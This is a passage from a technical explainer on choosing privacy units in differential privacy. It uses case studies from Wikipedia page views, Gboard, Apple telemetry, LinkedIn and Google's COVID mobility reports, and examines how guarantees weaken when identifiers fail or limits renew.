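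Bobocea and Smith used another method from the same work to build the first fully node-private training algorithm for records that link two people. The algorithm selects records separately for each number in the gradient, starting with the largest values. It handles positive and negative numbers separately. Adding a person can still cause a chain of replacements, but each value in the chain is no larger than the one before. The gains and losses alternate and mostly cancel, so the total changes by no more than the cap times the largest permitted value.

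They compared this algorithm with fixed-graph DP on two tasks at the same privacy settings. One was to predict from a comment whether a Wikipedia user had voted for or against a prospective administrator. The other was to sort Reddit comments into nine types, such as questions and jokes.

| | Wikipedia votes | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 160,000 | 50,000 |
| Users | 10,900 | 54,000 |
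| Median records per user | 4 | 1 |
| Most records for one user | 1,260 | 176 |
| Model parameters | 384 | 27,017 |
| Training time, fixed-graph DP | 11 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Training time, node DP | 4 minutes | 5 hours |

Both methods were about equally accurate on both tasks, so hiding the links took more time but barely reduced accuracy. This is encouraging, but the models were thousands of times smaller than even a small language model. The algorithm also requires each record to have exactly two owners, which rules out group chats and emails with several recipients, such as email 2. Aden-Ali and colleagues list records with more owners as an open problem.

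### People who are not in the conversation

Even node DP does not protect people from what others write about them elsewhere. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce and Bob then tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages would leave Bob's replies, and even deleting every conversation that includes her would leave the one between Bob and Charlie. They found a real case in the Enron emails, where an employee had sent a colleague the social security number of his wife, who did not work at Enron.

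DP's formal guarantee still holds in these cases, because Bob's message to Charlie would be in the dataset even if the publisher had left out Alice's data. Brown and colleagues object that people expect more from a model that supposedly preserves privacy. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for public use.

That conclusion would rule out much of the text for which publishers now use DP. Brown and colleagues accept that DP is useful when a person's secrets appear only in that person's records, as in a search history, and that training with DP is better than training without it. Their objection is strongest for messages, where people routinely discuss one another.

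### The secret as the privacy unit

Brown and colleagues' ideal is "secret-level" DP, in which adding or removing any piece of private information, wherever it appears, would hardly change the output. To achieve this, the publisher would have to find every passage that reveals the secret. If Bob asks Alice who will have custody of the children, he reveals the divorce without mentioning it, and a later message that describes her as single might do the same. DP is attractive partly because the publisher does not have to make such judgements.

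Removing duplicate records does not solve the problem either. *Empirical Privacy Variance* tracked 13 secrets in the Enron emails. Even after deduplication, each appeared word for word in more than one training example, and the most common was in about 3% of the examples.

Researchers have made more progress when someone marks the secrets in advance. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) requires a model trained on the real text to be hard to distinguish from one trained on the same text with the secret masked. It also extends this requirement to a list of related secrets that appear in up to k records.

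*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* considers a company that trains a model on its own code. The paper treats secrets much as the multi-attribution model treats users, since one file can contain several secrets and one secret can appear in many files. For each secret, the company estimates an attacker's chance of guessing it beforehand and sets a limit on the chance of reconstructing it from the model. The method then adjusts how often training uses each file so that no secret appears more often than its limit allows. In tests, this reduced the noise about eightfold and the test loss by about 7.5%, compared with training on the whole dataset without this adjustment.

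This guarantee is weaker than DP because it does not hide that a secret exists or which files contain it. The method also needs a complete list of the secrets and the files that contain them. The paper describes drawing up this list as perhaps the hardest part and leaves it as an open problem. The researchers did not test ways of finding secrets because companies cannot publish datasets of real ones.

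### What group privacy still offers

A publisher that cannot find secrets automatically can still use group privacy to calculate how well a shared secret is protected. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a family whose members separately discuss one relative's illness. If the illness appears in five users' data, the ε for the illness is 5 when the user-level ε is 1. Ignoring δ, an attacker who was 1% sure of the illness before the release could become 60% sure after it, compared with 2.7% if the illness appeared in only one user's data. If δ is 10⁻⁶ for one user, it rises to about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ for five.

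The multi-attribution model can give a better result if the relatives mainly talk to each other. Suppose the cap is 10 and every message about the illness has at least two of the five relatives as owners. The relatives' caps add up to 50, and each message counts towards at least two of them, so the publisher can select at most 25 such messages. If the training procedure protects any 10 selected records at ε = 1, it protects the contents of all 25 at ε = 3.

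Group privacy gives only a weak guarantee for a secret that many people share. If 40 employees each paste the same confidential contract into a chatbot once, the contract appears in 40 records from 40 users, so an ε of 1 per record or per user becomes 40 for the contract. As Ponomareva and colleagues point out, user-level DP offers no real advantage over example-level DP in such cases.

A secret can be just as sensitive when many people know it. Brown and colleagues cite the Panama Papers, a leak of legal and financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed privately for over a year before publication. They argue that a data publisher cannot choose a number of people beyond which information stops being secret, so it may be impossible to set a sensible group size in advance.

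Ponomareva and colleagues recommend removing recognisable personal details before training, as well as using DP. Simple pattern-matching software can find a phone number that 40 people have typed but cannot recognise a family's conversations about an illness.

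## When records cannot be matched to people

Even when a record concerns only one person, DP software needs an identifier, such as an account number, email address, device or browser cookie, to group it with that person's other records. The guarantee then covers the records that share an identifier. Most published "user-level" guarantees are therefore identifier-level. They protect whole people only if everyone has exactly one identifier and nobody shares it. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* notes that privacy units in real deployments "may not correspond to individuals", which makes the guarantee harder to interpret.

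Identifiers can fail to match people in two ways. In a false split, one person has several identifiers, so the software treats that person as several users. In a false merge, several people share an identifier, so the software treats them as one user.

### One person with several accounts

Suppose Ana uses the health-advice chatbot through a work account and a personal account, and the publisher releases statistics at ε = 1 per account. Removing Ana means removing two accounts, so by the group privacy theorem her ε is 2. An observer who was 50% sure that Ana used the chatbot could become 88% sure, compared with 73% if she had one account. If δ is 10⁻⁶ for each account, it is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ for Ana.

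Under zCDP, ρ is four times as large for a person with two accounts as for a person with one. In *DPolicy*, a paper on a system for managing the combined risk of many releases, Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from running a procedure twice on the same data, which only doubles ρ. The increase is smaller for two runs because each has independent noise, whereas two accounts can shift the same result in the same direction with only one draw of noise to mask them.

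A split does not always weaken the guarantee this much. Suppose the publisher caps each account at ten messages and adds Laplace noise to the total count, scaled so that a change of ten gives ε = 1. If Ana sends three messages from one account and four from the other, removing her changes the count by seven, so her ε is 0.7. Her ε exceeds 1 only if her accounts together contribute more than ten messages to the count.

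### Several people with one account

Suppose Ana and Ben share an account with two of her messages about back pain and two of his about insomnia. The account-level guarantee hides everything the two of them sent. To find what the release reveals about Ben alone, we compare the dataset with one in which the account holds only Ana's messages. Replace-one covers that change at ε. Under add-or-remove or zero-out, the change counts as two steps, like deleting one of a user's several messages. The privacy parameter for Ben alone can therefore be as high as 2ε, unless the definition lets neighbours differ in any subset of an account's records.

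The factor of two can occur in practice. Suppose the publisher keeps only the two newest messages from each account and counts them by topic. In the account Ana and Ben share, the two newest are Ben's, both about insomnia. Without Ben, the publisher would keep Ana's two messages about back pain. The insomnia count would fall by two and the back-pain count would rise by two, a total change of four. Removing the whole account would change the counts by only two, so noise calibrated to that change gives Ben an ε twice as large as the account's.

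False merges also reduce accuracy, because everyone who shares an identifier shares its cap. If 200 office workers appear under one internet address, a cap of ten messages discards nearly all of theirs. For privacy, though, a merge is usually the safer error, because it never raises a person's privacy loss above 2ε, while each additional account a person has can add another ε.

### Wikipedia page views

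The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, faced both problems because it avoids tracking its readers. It had published daily view counts for each page for almost 20 years before it began adding the reader's country. Editors and researchers had asked for this detail, but it could help a government identify people who read or edit particular pages. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the foundation and Tumult Labs, a privacy company, produced the new counts with DP. Most readers are not logged in, and the page-view logs contain no persistent identifier.

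Staff debated the privacy unit in public in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Apache Beam go prototype code for DP evaluation* (2021), a thread on the foundation's task tracker. One desktop computer could contribute up to 800 views a day before the foundation's filters classed it as automated. Staff worried most about editors, because anyone can see which pages an editor has changed and could look for the same pattern in the views from one country. They considered three ways to cap each reader's views:

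- *Internet address and browser type.* This combination would split someone who uses two devices or whose phone changes address during the day. It would merge people who use the same type of browser behind a shared address.
- *A temporary identifier.* The foundation could give each browser a unique cookie and delete the identifier after 24 hours. Staff rejected this because it would record a person's daily reading, and the foundation might later decide to keep it.
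- *A counter in the browser.* The browser could keep track of its own views and signal when it had reached the cap.

The foundation chose the counter. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add DP cookie for pageview filtering* (2022) gives the specification for the system, which went live on 6 February 2023 and works as follows:

1. The browser stores a cookie with scrambled codes for the articles it has loaded that day. The cookie expires at midnight UTC.
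2. When the browser requests an article, Wikimedia's front-end servers read the cookie. They mark the view for inclusion if the article is new and is among the first ten that day.
3. The logs record this yes-or-no mark but not the list of articles.
4. The next day, the software counts the included views for each page and country, adds Gaussian noise and removes every count below 90.

The release covers pages with at least 150 views worldwide and leaves out some countries that the foundation considers dangerous for journalists or internet freedom.

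A browser can add at most one to each of ten counts, so the distance between the results with and without it is at most √10. The foundation chose ρ = 0.015, which gives noise with a standard deviation of √(10 / (2 × 0.015)), or about 18. The threshold of 90 is nearly five standard deviations above zero, so a page with no views from a country has about a 1 in 2.4 million chance of appearing in the release.

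Adeleye and colleagues list the privacy unit as "one user-day", but explain that they try to protect each device on each day. The real unit is even narrower, because each browser has its own cookie and the servers count each language edition separately. A person who reads the English and French editions in one browser has two caps, as does someone who uses a phone and a laptop. The table shows how this affects a reader's guarantee for one day, using the exact condition for Gaussian noise.

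| Articles viewed in one edition | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| One article in one browser | 0.0015 | 0.18 |
| Ten articles in one browser | 0.015 | 0.62 |
| Ten articles in each of two browsers, all different | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| The same ten articles in two browsers | 0.06 | 1.33 |

Desfontaines lists a slightly more cautious ε of 0.72 for the standard case of ten articles in one browser. Even the last row shows a fairly strong guarantee, so a second device does little harm here.

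Readers who block cookies may have much less protection. When an engineer tested the new code with a request without cookies, the servers marked the view for inclusion. A browser that never returns the cookie would therefore appear to load its first article every time. If it loaded one article 100 times in a day, and no other filter removed those views, that article's count would rise by more than five times the standard deviation of the noise.

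One participant in the 2021 discussion doubted that a cap would help, because the foundation already published the total views for every page. Anyone could compare the two datasets and estimate how many views the cap had removed. Another replied that DP limits only what the new release adds to existing knowledge. If an observer knows that a page had 100 views, that 99 came from one country, and that the remaining view came from a particular editor, the observer still cannot tell with any confidence from that country's noisy count whether the editor was there too.

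### Page views from before the cookie

Adeleye and colleagues could not use the cookie for older data, because the foundation keeps individual page-view records for only 90 days and then reduces them to hourly totals. Those totals don't show which views came from the same reader, so they protected a fixed number of page views per day instead, using Laplace noise.

| Period | Unit | Guarantee | Standard deviation of noise | Smallest count published | False entries |
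|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 to 8 February 2017 | 300 page views in a day | ε = 1 | 424 | 3,500 | Under 20% |
| 9 February 2017 to 5 February 2023 | 30 page views in a day | ε = 1 | 42 | 450 | Under 0.1% |
| Since 6 February 2023 | One device-day, approximately | ρ = 0.015 | 18 | 90 | Under 0.01% |

False entries are published counts for pages that had no views from that country on that day. The privacy unit for the earliest period is larger because the logs then counted each refresh of an editor's preview as a page view, so one long editing session could produce many views.

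The older data has no cap on a reader's views, so ε grows in proportion to them. In the data from 2017 to 2023, someone with three views in a day has an ε of 0.1, and someone with 60 has an ε of 2. The foundation's filters would class a computer as automated at 800 views, which corresponds to an ε of about 27.

This unit gives weaker protection to people who view many pages, but it does not depend on matching views to people. Someone who views 15 pages on a phone and 15 on a laptop has an ε of 1, the same as someone who views all 30 on one device. A publisher who has lost all identifiers can still state this kind of guarantee accurately, as long as readers understand that it applies to page views.

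The extra noise removed a lot of useful data. In the earliest period, the release omitted up to 40% of the 1,000 largest counts on a day, compared with a median of less than 8% between 2017 and 2023. Even so, the older data added more than 135 million counts, covering 325 billion page views over more than 2,000 days from 2015 to 2021. For recent data, the project raised the typical number of counts per day from 9,000 to 360,000, and the page views they cover from 50 million to 120 million.

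Wikimedia's editor statistics deliberately use a privacy unit smaller than a person. According to Desfontaines, the monthly releases protect one editor's activity in one project and one country at ε = 2. Someone who edits both the English and French Wikipedias at home and abroad can have four of these units in a month, with a combined ε of up to 8. Küchler and colleagues point out that the viewing and editing statistics define users differently and cover different periods and regions, which makes their combined risk hard to assess. They warn that narrow units can produce attractively low values of ε and a false sense of privacy.

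### Gboard and the device as a person

Google uses the device in place of the person as the privacy unit for its phone keyboard, Gboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that suggest words as people type. Google trains them by federated learning, so the server does not need an account identifier to group each person's text.

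In each training round, the server sends the current model to at least 6,500 devices that are charging and have an unmetered internet connection. Each device trains the model on its own text and returns one update, clipped to a maximum length. The server sums the updates and adds noise. A timer on each device stops it from taking part again for a set period, which was between two and six days for the models in the paper's main results.

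At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the guarantees range from ε = 4.49 (ρ = 0.25) for a US English model to ε = 13.69 (ρ = 1.86) for a European Portuguese model. Each guarantee covers all the text on one device and every round in which the device took part during one training run, but not the tuning of the training settings, the choice of the final model or other training runs. A German device could help train both a model that predicts the next word (ρ = 0.48) and one that ranks possible corrections (ρ = 0.89). Its combined ρ would be 1.37, or an ε of about 11.5.

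Other papers describe Gboard's privacy unit differently. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) calls the guarantee user-level and says it covers all the examples from "any one particular Gboard user", which is accurate only for people with one device. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025), a survey of published DP settings, gives the unit as "User device per 24 hours". This understates the protection, because the guarantee covers the whole training run and the timer only limits how often a device takes part.

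The survey also gives an ε of 4.799 for ρ = 0.25, instead of 4.49. The general conversion that it cites,

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)),

gives 5.05. Leaving out the first ρ gives 4.799, so the survey's figure is probably a slip. Xu and colleagues obtained 4.49 with a more precise method.

Xu and colleagues say that device-level DP matches user-level DP for someone with one device, is weaker for someone with two participating devices, and is stronger when several people share a device. If someone's phone and tablet both helped train the US English model, the owner's ρ could reach 1.0, which corresponds to an ε of about 9.6. In the same case, ε for the Portuguese model could reach about 31.

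The Portuguese case is also more likely to occur. Google estimated that about 830,000 devices were available for that model, and training used at least 3.4 million device updates, an average of about four per device. The US model used at least 8.8 million updates from a population of about 15 million, which means many devices probably never took part.

A device-level guarantee hides everything that a family types on a shared tablet. But for one family member, the proven limit is again up to four times the published ρ, because Google uses the zero-out rule. In the worst case, removing that person's text could reverse the direction of the tablet's update rather than reduce it to zero. The real effect is probably much smaller if the rest of the family types similar things.

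A publisher who cannot match devices to people can compensate by protecting each device more strongly. Desfontaines lists newer Gboard models with ρ between 0.014 and 0.15. At ρ = 0.014, someone with four devices has a ρ of at most 0.224, below the 0.25 for a single device in the 2023 US English model.

### Deleting identifiers

Deleting identifiers protects people from the organisation that holds their data. An employee, a hacker or a court cannot obtain someone's reading history if the organisation never kept it. But without identifiers, the organisation cannot cap each person's contribution, so it cannot give a user-level guarantee when it releases statistics.

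In the Wikimedia discussion, one participant argued that the foundation's privacy policy ruled out user-level DP because it prohibited keeping data about individual users. Another replied that the foundation needed identifiers only while it applied the cap and could delete them afterwards. This is correct for new data, but it does not help with data whose identifiers have already been deleted. An organisation that expects to publish statistics should therefore apply the cap before it deletes the identifiers, or have each device apply the cap.

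Device-side caps have their own drawbacks. The publisher has to choose the cap in advance, use it for every later release, and trust devices to follow the rules. Gboard's guarantee covers only devices that obey the participation limits, although a device that breaks them does not weaken the protection of others. Wikipedia's method keeps the first ten articles of the day instead of a random ten, which could bias the counts towards what people read first, though Wikimedia staff thought this was unlikely.

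The foundation has since become more willing to use identifiers. In 2025 it introduced a unique browser cookie for testing new features, resisting attacks and analysing visitor trends, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *SDS 2.4.4 Edge Uniques Production Cookie Deployment* explains. Its front-end servers process the identifier in real time and never store it in traffic logs or databases. But the cookie identifies only a browser, so it cannot link a person's phone to their laptop.

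### Linking accounts to people

To get closer to person-level DP, a publisher can try to link each person's accounts by comparing names, dates of birth, phone numbers or other details. The linked file is itself sensitive, because it can connect activities that people deliberately kept apart. It will also contain errors. A strict matching rule leaves false splits when people have changed their name or mistyped their date of birth, while a loose rule creates false merges between strangers with similar details.

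Publishers rarely know how common these errors are. Wikimedia Foundation's *Unique devices* calls device counts a reliable proxy for readers but acknowledges that one reader can use several devices. Neither Adeleye and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues estimate how many people use more than one. Without that number, it is unclear whether the published guarantee applies to nearly everyone or only to a narrow majority.

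Even fairly accurate linking can leave many people with weaker protection. Suppose a service has a million users, 10% of them have two accounts, and the software correctly links 90% of those pairs. The published ε applies to 99% of users, but the other 10,000 have an ε up to twice as large. Because false splits can do more harm to privacy than false merges, a publisher in doubt should usually treat similar accounts as one person and accept some loss of accuracy.

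Linking can also undermine the guarantee if one person's data affects how the software groups other people. Suppose 50 employees' accounts each share a contact detail with an administrator's account but share nothing with one another. Software that joins all connected accounts would treat the 51 accounts as one user, so a cap of ten records per user would let them contribute only ten in total. Without the administrator's account, the employees would count as 50 users and could contribute 500 records, a difference that noise calibrated to a cap of ten could not hide.

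The publisher can avoid this problem by treating the links between accounts as fixed and public, much as fixed-graph DP treats the links between people and records. The guarantee then protects the contents of a person's accounts, but not the links between them.

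## Guarantees that renew each day or month

The privacy guarantee for Wikipedia's page-view data renews every midnight. Many other publishers that release statistics regularly also choose a unit larger than a record but smaller than a user, such as everything one user did in a day (a user-day) or in a calendar month (a user-month).

Publishers use these units because a fixed lifetime limit would run out. Suppose a health service wants to publish a daily count for ten years and keep each patient's total ε at 10. It can use an ε of only 1/365 a day, so the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 516. If it uses 0.1 a day, it has to stop after 100 days. Küchler and colleagues describe one way to continue, which is to replace users with new ones once their allowance runs out. This could work for a company that samples its customers, but not for a service that has to count all its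 patients.

### How the bound grows

Suppose a pharmacy publishes the number of people who come each day for a supervised dose of methadone, at ε = 1 per user-day. Someone who comes once affects only one count, so the worst-case bound on their privacy loss stays at 1 however long the pharmacy keeps publishing. After a year, the bound is 52 for someone who comes every week and 365, too high to be a practical limit, for someone who comes every day.

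On any one day, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 hides whether Ben came. But an attacker who knows all the other clients could subtract them from each day's count and average the remainders over 30 days. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of only 0.26, so a client who came every day would stand out clearly.

Accounting with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) lowers the yearly bound on ε, proportionally more when the daily ε is small. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound falls from 365 to 283 for a daily ε of 1, and from 36.5 to 11.9 for a daily ε of 0.1.

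A single event keeps its original bound only if the publisher uses each day's data once. LinkedIn publishes monthly reports on hiring that each cover three months, so one job change appears in three of them. Desfontaines therefore triples the published ε, from 4.8 to 14.4. A related report on skills looks back five years, so for someone whose listed skills never change, an ε of 0.1 a month adds up to 6 over that period. Küchler and colleagues similarly point out that a daily guarantee offers no extra protection for fixed facts, such as country of residence, that a publisher may attach to every day's records.

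Guarantees over different periods are also hard to compare. Desfontaines compares a process with ε = 0.2 per user-day to one with ε = 3 per user-month. The daily process protects a single day better, because the monthly process's ε for one day could be as high as 3. Over 30 days, the daily process's bound rises to 6, so the monthly process protects a whole month better.

### Limits for each analyst or advertiser

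A publisher can also divide a user's data by who receives the results. Online advertisers, for example, want to know which adverts led to purchases. *Differentially Private Ad Conversion Measurement* (Delaney, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) considers a unit that covers one user's dealings with one advertiser: every advert from that advertiser that the user saw or clicked, on any website, and everything the user bought from it. This can stop a website's advertising partner from learning that a visitor later went to a sensitive shop. It does not necessarily protect against what someone could infer by combining the user's dealings with many advertisers.

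The table shows what some of these units protect at the stated ε.

| Unit | Protected | Not protected at the same ε |
|---|---|---|
| User-day | One visit to a clinic | Weekly appointments |
| User-month | A two-week course of treatment within one month | A chronic illness that affects every month's data |
| User-month-analyst | One month's activity, from one analyst | The same activity, from analysts who pool their results |
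| User-advertiser | Purchases from one shop | A pattern of purchases from many shops |

Delaney and colleagues note that systems commonly add a time period to units such as user-advertiser, so the limit for each advertiser also renews. Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues (2025) write that current designs for Privacy-Preserving Attribution, a proposed browser system, lack a principled way to manage these limits. They propose a budget manager that clarifies what a limit for each site means.

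### Apple's telemetry

In 2016 Apple announced that it would collect some usage data with local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise to its data before sending it, so the guarantee protects users from Apple itself. Apple did not publish ε, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out its value by decompiling the software and watching it run (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

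They found that each record had an ε of 1 or 2 and each type of data had a separate daily allowance. The configuration allowed two new words at ε = 2 each, and ten links into apps, one emoji and one search record at ε = 1 each, for a total ε of 16 a day. The Mac software did not yet collect the links, so its actual maximum was 6. The maximum on iPhones was 14.

Unused allowances also rolled over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days, then typed two in each of ten languages, could send ten emoji records that day and ten the next. The ε for each of those days would be 10, although the daily allowance for emoji was 1. Tang and colleagues found no lifetime limit.

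Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, called an ε of 14 a day "relatively pointless", according to 9to5Mac, a technology news site. He gave the example of a medical condition that affects one person in a million. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, one day's data could raise an observer's belief that a user has the condition to about 50%, and a second day's data could raise it to near certainty.

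Apple replied that the researchers were wrong to add up ε across different types of data because it did not, for example, link emoji use with health data. It also said that it did not build profiles of people over time and that it discarded identifiers such as IP addresses. The researchers answered that users would then have to trust Apple, and that DP is meant to make that trust unnecessary. Apple's argument is a reasonable account of the risk if Apple keeps its word, but it does not change the mathematical guarantee. Access Now, a digital rights group, praised the use of a single allowance for related measurements.

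Apple has since disclosed more. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, which covers software from 2017, gives these limits:

| Data | ε per submission | Submissions per day | Daily ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Search hints | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Emoji | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Types of health data edited | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Websites that drain the battery | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Websites that play video automatically | 4 | 2 | 8 |

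Someone who reaches every limit has a daily ε of 38. Desfontaines lists an ε of 16 instead of 8 each for new words and automatic video, which would raise the total to 54. Apple acknowledges in its overview that many observations of a single user could in theory reveal that person's activity. It says it stores no identifiers with the data and keeps the data for at most 18 months.

In a 2025 article about Apple Intelligence, its generative AI features, Apple describes asking randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a piece of text. The devices send noisy answers, and Apple says that it cannot discover a term unless hundreds of people use it. Apple uses a similar method to find which artificial emails most resemble its users' real ones. Only people who share device analytics take part. The article gives no ε, privacy unit or renewal period, so readers cannot tell how the protection changes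 for someone whose device answers repeatedly.

### LinkedIn's monthly limit

LinkedIn applies a separate privacy limit to each analyst who uses its Audience Engagements API, a service that tells marketers which articles groups of members read. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) reports a monthly limit of ε = 34.9 and δ = 7 × 10⁻⁹. Each analyst gets 3,000 units to use on results, each with ε = 0.15. Adding these values would give ε = 450, but a tighter composition theorem lowers the total to 34.9.

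Rogers and colleagues chose these settings by considering particular attacks. In one, an analyst asks the same question every day for 30 days while the true count stays the same, then averages the answers. The average has about an 11% chance of rounding to the true count. Their calculation covers only one month. If the analyst kept asking for a year and the count never changed, the chance would rise to about 39%.

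The 3,000-unit limit is based on another attack, in which an analyst compares two long lists of results for groups that differ by one person. With this limit, on average, fewer than one item would have noise small enough in both lists to reveal its true counts. The limit would leave more than 93% of analysts unaffected.

LinkedIn keeps the data for 30 days, and Rogers and colleagues argue that a limit can renew if the data behind it is replaced at a similar rate. This works less well when the 30 days span two calendar months. An article that someone read on 20 June stays in the data until about 20 July, so an analyst could query it under both June's and July's allowances. Adding the two allowances, ε for that one event could reach 69.8. Replacing the data also does not help someone who reads about the same illness every month.

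The limit also assumes that analysts do not share results, since two who did could double ε. LinkedIn reduces this risk by giving everyone the same noisy answer to the same question on the same day, so analysts cannot average their answers to reduce the noise. They could still combine answers to different questions. Rogers and colleagues mention that all analysts at one company could share a single allowance instead of each having their own.

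### Google's mobility reports

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google published daily figures on how much people's movements had changed, using data from people who had switched on Location History. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) uses the user-day as the privacy unit.

They count visits to seven categories of place, such as parks and pharmacies, at country, regional and county level. For one visit, ε is 0.11 at country level, 0.11 at regional level and 0.22 at county level, or 0.44 in total. Each user can contribute up to four combinations of category and place at each level, which brings the total for visits to 1.76. Time at home adds 0.44 and attendance at work another 0.44, so the overall total is 2.64 a day.

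One trip to a pharmacy therefore has a bound of 0.44 for someone who stays below the cap. But most people spend time at home every day, usually in the same county, so the bound for that part of the data reaches about 161 in a year. According to the abstract, the process is designed to ensure that nobody can derive "an individual's location, movement, or contacts" from the results. A daily unit does not support such a broad promise about regular movements.

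The disclosure otherwise gives the noise and ε for every measurement. When Google changed how it calculated a figure, it used extra ε, typically 10% of the usual amount, to keep the new numbers comparable with the old ones. Aktay and colleagues do not give a total for these adjustments.

| | Apple | LinkedIn | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One submission, with a daily cap | User-month-analyst | User-day |
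| ε | 2 to 8 a day for each type of data | 34.9 a month | 2.64 a day |
| Renewal | Daily | Monthly | Daily |
| Sum over a year | 730 to 2,920 for each type of data | 419 for each analyst | 964 |
| Missing from the disclosure | Any ε for Apple Intelligence | ε for analysts who share results | Total ε for adjustments |

The three systems cannot be ranked by their values of ε, because Apple's noise protects people from the company that collects the data, whereas LinkedIn and Google hold the original records and protect people only from those who see the results.

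### Whether the worst case matters

Near and colleagues warn that privacy limits that reset can be much weaker than those that do not. In their two-hypothesis test, "Ben collected methadone every day this year" and "Ben never did" differ by 365 user-days, so they are far from being neighbours.

The argument for renewing limits is that few attackers can do what the worst case assumes. An attacker would need to know the movements of nearly everyone else in the county to find one regular visitor in Google's figures. Google also published only percentage changes and left out any figure based on fewer than 100 users. Rogers and colleagues call it "overly simplistic" to judge a whole system by whether ε stays below a fixed threshold. Küchler and colleagues note that the best known attacks on trained models match the theoretical limit when the attacker has every advantage, but may fall well short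 of it under more realistic conditions.

This is a good argument against treating an annual ε of 964 as a forecast of harm, but a weaker reason to ignore accumulation, because researchers have found practical problems in two systems of this kind. Küchler and colleagues cite Gadotti and others, who used repeated observations to extract sensitive information from Apple's collection method. They also cite Houssiau and others, who showed that mistaken assumptions about the privacy unit gave a false sense of security about an earlier release of Google location data. According to Desfontaines, that release's ε of 0.66 covered only whether someone made a trip between two particular areas in a particular week. The original paper did not state the unit, and the researchers later published a clarification.

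When devices send in data, how well a guarantee that renews each day or month protects a person depends largely on whether anyone can link that person's submissions over time. For published statistics, it depends on how much an attacker already knows about everyone else.

### Tracking several units together

An organisation can enforce a daily limit and a lifetime limit at the same time. DPolicy, a system built by Küchler and colleagues, checks each proposed release against a set of rules and allows the release only if it satisfies every rule that applies. Each rule specifies a privacy unit, a maximum ε and δ, and the releases that count towards that maximum.

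Suppose a company publishes a daily count at ε = 0.1 per user-day and trains a new model each month at ε = 2 per user-month. If the monthly guarantee also covers any part of a month, the bounds are:

- for one day, 0.1 + 2 = 2.1
- for a 31-day month, 3.1 + 2 = 5.1
- for a year, 36.5 + 24 = 60.5

The company sets a daily limit of 5 and a monthly limit of 6. A second monthly model at ε = 2 would raise the daily bound to 4.1, which is within the limit, but it would raise the monthly bound to 7.1, so DPolicy would reject it. With only a monthly limit, one release could use the whole month's allowance on a single day's data.

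Küchler and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 20 weeks with about 500 requests a week. Half the requests used data from one particular month. DPolicy stayed within the intended ε of 3, but a system with only an overall limit for each user eventually exceeded it for some months because it could not distinguish requests for the same month's data from requests for different months' data.

The system has to account for each release's privacy loss in every unit, and a general conversion between units can greatly overstate that loss. Küchler and colleagues use group privacy to convert Wikipedia's daily guarantee into a monthly ε of 41.94 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and calculate that a cap of 70 views a month would reduce this to 6.72. But Wikipedia adds fresh noise to each day's counts, so the 31 daily values of ρ add up to 0.465, which gives an ε of about 5.5 even without a monthly cap.

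DPolicy can also include releases made before an organisation adopted it, but it cannot undo their privacy loss, and the organisation generally cannot add contribution bounds to them afterwards. DPolicy relies on staff to label each release correctly with the data it uses. If someone omits a label, the rule meant to limit that release may not apply to it.

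## Protecting a whole organisation

Even a lifetime guarantee for each person can fail to protect their employer. In the earlier example of 40 employees who paste the same contract into a chatbot, a user-level ε of 1 becomes 40 for the contract. If the privacy unit is the employer, the contract's ε stays at 1 however many employees paste it. If staff at the other company that signed the contract also paste it, two units contain it and its ε is 2.

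Hospitals that pool patient records have a similar problem. Patient-level DP can hide whether one person caught an infection after surgery, but it preserves patterns across thousands of patients, including one hospital's high infection rate.

Some publishers are legally required to protect organisations. Finley, Caruso and colleagues note in *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) that Title 13 of the US Code prohibits the Census Bureau from publishing information that could disclose the data of a specific business or person. Other laws protect tax records and the data that farms give to the Department of Agriculture.

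A household is a natural unit when its members share an address, an electricity meter or a census form. Protecting a whole household also reduces accuracy fairly little, because households, unlike employers, have a natural limit on their size. If no household has more than ten members, a count of residents needs ten times as much noise as it would to hide one person. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which hardly matters for a town of 5,000.

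### Presence and size

An organisation may want to hide that it took part in a study, or only what its data contains. A hospital that contributes to research on surgical errors might want to hide its participation, but a shop's existence is public. In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) argue that hiding whether a business is in the data is often the wrong aim for business statistics. They study the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), which covers more than ten million US establishments, each a single place of business such as one branch of a restaurant chain. The QCEW treats each establishment's county, industry and type of ownership as public, and its wages and number of employees as confidential.

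Protecting individual employees would not keep an organisation's figures confidential. Disneyland Resort in California says it has about 36,000 employees. If an agency added enough noise to the published count to hide one employee at ε = 1, the noise would rarely exceed 3, so a competitor would learn the resort's size almost exactly.

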